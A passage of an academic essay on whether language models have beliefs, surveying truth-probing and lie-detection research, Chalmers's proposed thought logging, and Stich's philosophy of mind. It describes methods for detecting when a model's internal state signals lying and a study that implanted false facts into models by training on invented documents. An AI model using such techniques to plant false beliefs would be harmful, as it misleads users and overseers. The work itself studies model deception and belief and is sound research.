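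### States that separate truth from falsehood

Other researchers looked for a state that distinguishes the sentences a model treats as true, whatever their subject. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected true and false statements on six topics, including cities and chemical elements. They trained a small classifier on a model's activations for all the topics but one, and tested it on the one left out. Average accuracy was 71 to 83 per cent, depending on the model.

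Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, dispensed with truth labels. They recorded a model's activations for each yes-or-no question twice, once with "yes" as the answer and once with "no". They then trained a probe that gives each version a score between 0 and 1, so as to minimise

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

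The first term is zero if the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term penalises a probe that scores every statement 0.5. Across six models and ten question sets, this method was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

The method resembles Stich's approach, because it looks for states whose relations mirror a formal relation between sentences. Such relations don't fully determine what the states represent. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same loss, 0.01, as scores of 0.1 and 0.9, so the objective can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood.

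Adding other logical relations does not necessarily help. If we swap true and false throughout, and also swap the readings of "and" and "or", every logical relation still holds, as with the gate that can be read as AND or OR. To choose between the two readings, a researcher could use her knowledge of what "and" means. She could also look at the model's behavior, since it will normally assert the sentences in one group and not those in the other. Using behavior this way needs no semantic interpretation of the internal state.

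In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) found a more serious problem by proving that arbitrary features, not just truth, can satisfy the objective. In some of their experiments, the prompts included a fictional character's opinion, and the method recovered that opinion instead of the right answer.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both kinds of probe by adding "not" to statements like those the probes had learned from. The probes did poorly, in some cases no better than guessing. A probe that has learned which words go together, for example, would accept both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Levinstein and Herrmann left open whether language models have beliefs. They argued that keeping track of the truth might well help a model predict text, but that these probes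 had not shown that any model does so.

Later work suggests a reason for this failure. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, found that two directions are needed to describe how several models separate true statements from false ones. Along one direction, g, true statements are on the same side whether or not they contain a negation. Along the other, h, negation reverses the sides. Suppose that g has length 1, h has length 2, and the two are at right angles. Relative to the average for its kind, each statement's activation is then

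| Statement | Activation | Score on a probe along g + h |
|---|---|---|
| true, without "not" | g + h | 5 |
| false, without "not" | −g − h | −5 |
| true, with "not" | g − h | −3 |
| false, with "not" | −g + h | 3 |

A probe trained only on statements without "not" will learn a direction like g + h, because that direction best separates the true statements from the false ones. It then gets every negated statement wrong. A probe along g alone correctly classifies statements with and without "not", and a researcher can find g by including negated statements in the training data. The resulting classifier detected simple lies with 94 per cent accuracy.

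In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that probes trained on one set of simple statements often worked on sets with a different subject and structure, especially in larger models. They also found causal evidence, since shifting activations along a truth direction could make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four criteria for deciding when an internal state is enough like a belief:

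- Accuracy: it is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: it fits together logically, so that a sentence and its negation don't both count as true.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

These criteria are stricter than Harding's, which a state for a single grammatical property could meet. A state can satisfy them to varying degrees, which is relevant to Stich's complaint in his 1994 review that writers on neural networks never said when a network in training begins to represent something, or whether it does so by degrees. A researcher can check use just by intervening and watching the output. Checking coherence requires knowing which sentences negate which, and checking accuracy requires knowing what the sentences say and whether they are true.

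In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) applied similar standards to facts implanted in language models. They tested whether an implanted fact affected reasoning several steps away, such as rough numerical estimates; whether the model maintained the fact when challenged directly; and whether probes showed that the model represented the fact like its other knowledge. Prompting and edits to particular weights failed to implant facts deeply. Training a model on many invented documents that treated the fact as true often succeeded, but facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile, and probes detected differences in how the model represented them.

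### A log of a system's thoughts

David Chalmers has proposed a larger programme, propositional interpretability, which aims to explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, as we explain people by their beliefs and desires. The main challenge he sets, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is thought logging. A thought logger would take a description of a system's algorithm, perhaps with relevant facts about its environment, and list as many of the system's attitudes over time as possible. It might record that the system believes the user is a doctor, or wants to finish a program. A more ambitious logger would also record the mechanism behind each attitude. Chalmers notes that we can identify even people's attitudes only piecemeal, mostly from behaviour.

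A list of active features would not be enough to identify a belief, because "Dogs chase cats" and "Cats chase dogs" are different propositions but could activate the same features for dogs, cats and chasing. Williams and colleagues consider it an open question how a model combines vehicles for objects and properties into vehicles for facts.

Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into English, look more like a thought log because their output can contain whole propositions. But they are a poor basis for one as long as true accounts of an activation score only slightly better than partly falsified ones. Even a good description might report a proposition that the model is only reading about. Before logging it as a belief, a researcher would also need evidence that the model believes it, of the kind that Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria require.

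### Whether a description without content would do as well

The phrase "the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" trivially defines a state by its content, just as "word for grain" defines a word by its meaning. The important question is whether some type defined without content would include the same states and support the same predictions.

For a single model and a known range of questions, these states could probably be identified without semantic interpretation. The edit that made the model place the tower in Rome is a list of numbers, and so is a truth direction. A program could use them to predict that the model will write "Rome" without any information about towers or cities. The difference between believing something and merely supposing it also seems to be a matter of causal role. For instance, a model that supposes something for a story should stop relying on it when the story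 ends.

Predictions about new situations are harder to make without content. Someone who knows only that a numbered state makes "Rome" more likely after certain strings can predict the model's answers to those strings. If they also know that the model believes the tower is in Rome, and that this belief is well connected to its other beliefs, they can predict that the model will send a tourist to Italy and give a short travel time from the tower to the Colosseum. A theory of Stich's kind could match these predictions by adding uninterpreted formulas and causal generalisations about tourists, flights and distances. But the theorist would have to find the generalisations one by one, and the obvious way to do so is to ask what would follow if the tower were in Rome. This is dependence in discovery, as with a feature, but on a much larger scale because a belief has consequences on almost any subject.

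The case for constitutive dependence is stronger when the predictions concern the world as well as the model's output. When the model is asked in two different years who a country's president is, a log based only on its algorithm would have the same entry both times, which is enough to predict what the model will write. But suppose the model is also booking a meeting with the president. Whether it contacts the right person depends on the year, so an explanation of why it succeeded the first time and failed the second has to mention something outside the model. Chalmers allows for this by letting a thought logger use facts about the environment. Stich would say that the model was in the same psychological state both times and that only its surroundings had changed. His critics would say that the two beliefs were different because they were about different times. Both sides can accept every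 prediction about what the model will do, so experiments on the model's internal states will not decide between them.
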